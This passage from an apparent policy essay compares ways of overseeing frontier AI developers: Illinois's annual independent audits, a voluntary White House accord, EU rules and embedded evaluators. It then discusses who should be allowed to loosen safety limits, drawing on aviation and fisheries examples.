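Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take very large amounts of computing to train. From January 2028 each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the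 audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

New York's version of the law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). An annual audit is better suited to catching drift. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered by the audit rule.

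Each company still writes its own framework. If it loosens a limit, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor then checks its conduct against the looser version. The Act can therefore expose a company that secretly departs from its policy, but it does not prevent the company from openly rewriting that policy. It also creates a dated public record of every major change and the reason given, which would help researchers tell whether a company loosened a limit because of what it had learned or because deviations had come to seem normal.

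From January 2027, a large developer must also hold a current disclosure statement to develop or operate such a model in Illinois. This permission lapses unless the developer renews the statement every year, but the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners, so it works more like a registration than a safety approval.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a voluntary one-page White House accord that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for controls on how models behave in training and use, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to make the company fix what the audits find. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord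 has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies have since set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they cannot easily judge standards that the companies set for themselves.

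Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see test results and internal disagreements that are never published, which would reduce structural secrecy. But the promise is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it. Barkett and colleagues argue for evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, get their funding elsewhere and publish their own findings. They point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines.

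| Rule | Who writes the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU human oversight, from December 2027 | EU lawmakers | National authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois audits, from January 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor, every year | Penalties of up to $3 million |
| White House accord | The signatories | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
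| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Outsiders the developer admits | No legal penalty |

### Who may move the limit

A fixed limit can be wrong from the start or become outdated. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour rests on two rough assumptions about 1960s airliners, and a modern jet may well have more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically. Even with a hundred, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would lose five aircraft a year if each failure were as likely as the limit allows. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because safety in service has been acceptable with these values and its other design rules in place. Shuttle managers also cited past success, but from only 24 flights, while airliners have flown millions.

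People can also meet a limit without achieving its purpose. A company that must review every decision can tell its staff to click faster. The share reviewed will stay at 100 per cent, so the cumulative alarm would not go off. The company would do better to mix some doctored claims in with the real ones each month and apply the alarm to the share that staff catch. Someone other than the head of refunds should choose the doctored claims, or they may become easier to spot over time.

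The harder problem is that whoever sets a limit can usually move it. The EU postponed its own deadlines, and Illinois legislators delayed the audit requirement by a year before passing the bill. Delay can be reasonable. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports an objection from the industry group TechNet that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An extra year allows time to write such standards, though the Act does not require anyone to finish them by then. The Act's sponsor thought specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

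Fisheries managers deal with this partly by treating targets and limits differently. The *Commonwealth Fisheries Policies review*, which examined Australia's federal fisheries rules, recommended starting from the default target and allowing another if sufficient evidence suggests it would serve several groups better. It also supported different targets for different species in the same fishery, as long as every species stays above its limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust how much review it aims for as its software improves, while keeping a minimum that it cannot change alone.

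Loosening a limit should be harder than tightening it. Staff who see a danger need to be able to tighten the limit the same day. A proposal to loosen it should go to someone who gains nothing from going ahead, like the scientific advisers who cap American fish catches. The proposal should rest on evidence other than the result that broke the limit, and the old value should stay in the record. Capping the size of each change is not enough, because twenty successive cuts of 5 per cent would still reduce review to 36 per cent of its original level.

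Outsiders can also fail, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A regulator who is blamed for accidents, but not for the errors that better software would have prevented, may also keep a limit long after the evidence no longer supports it. Reviewing each limit on a fixed date, and considering the case for both loosening and tightening it, would help with both problems.

Under these rules, the head of refunds could have sent photographed receipts back to clerks on the afternoon that blurred photographs pushed the refund desk over its limit of 1 error in 100. To raise the limit to 1.5 in 100, she would have needed an outsider's agreement and a reason that would have been valid before the audit, such as proof that clerks had always made 2 errors in 100.
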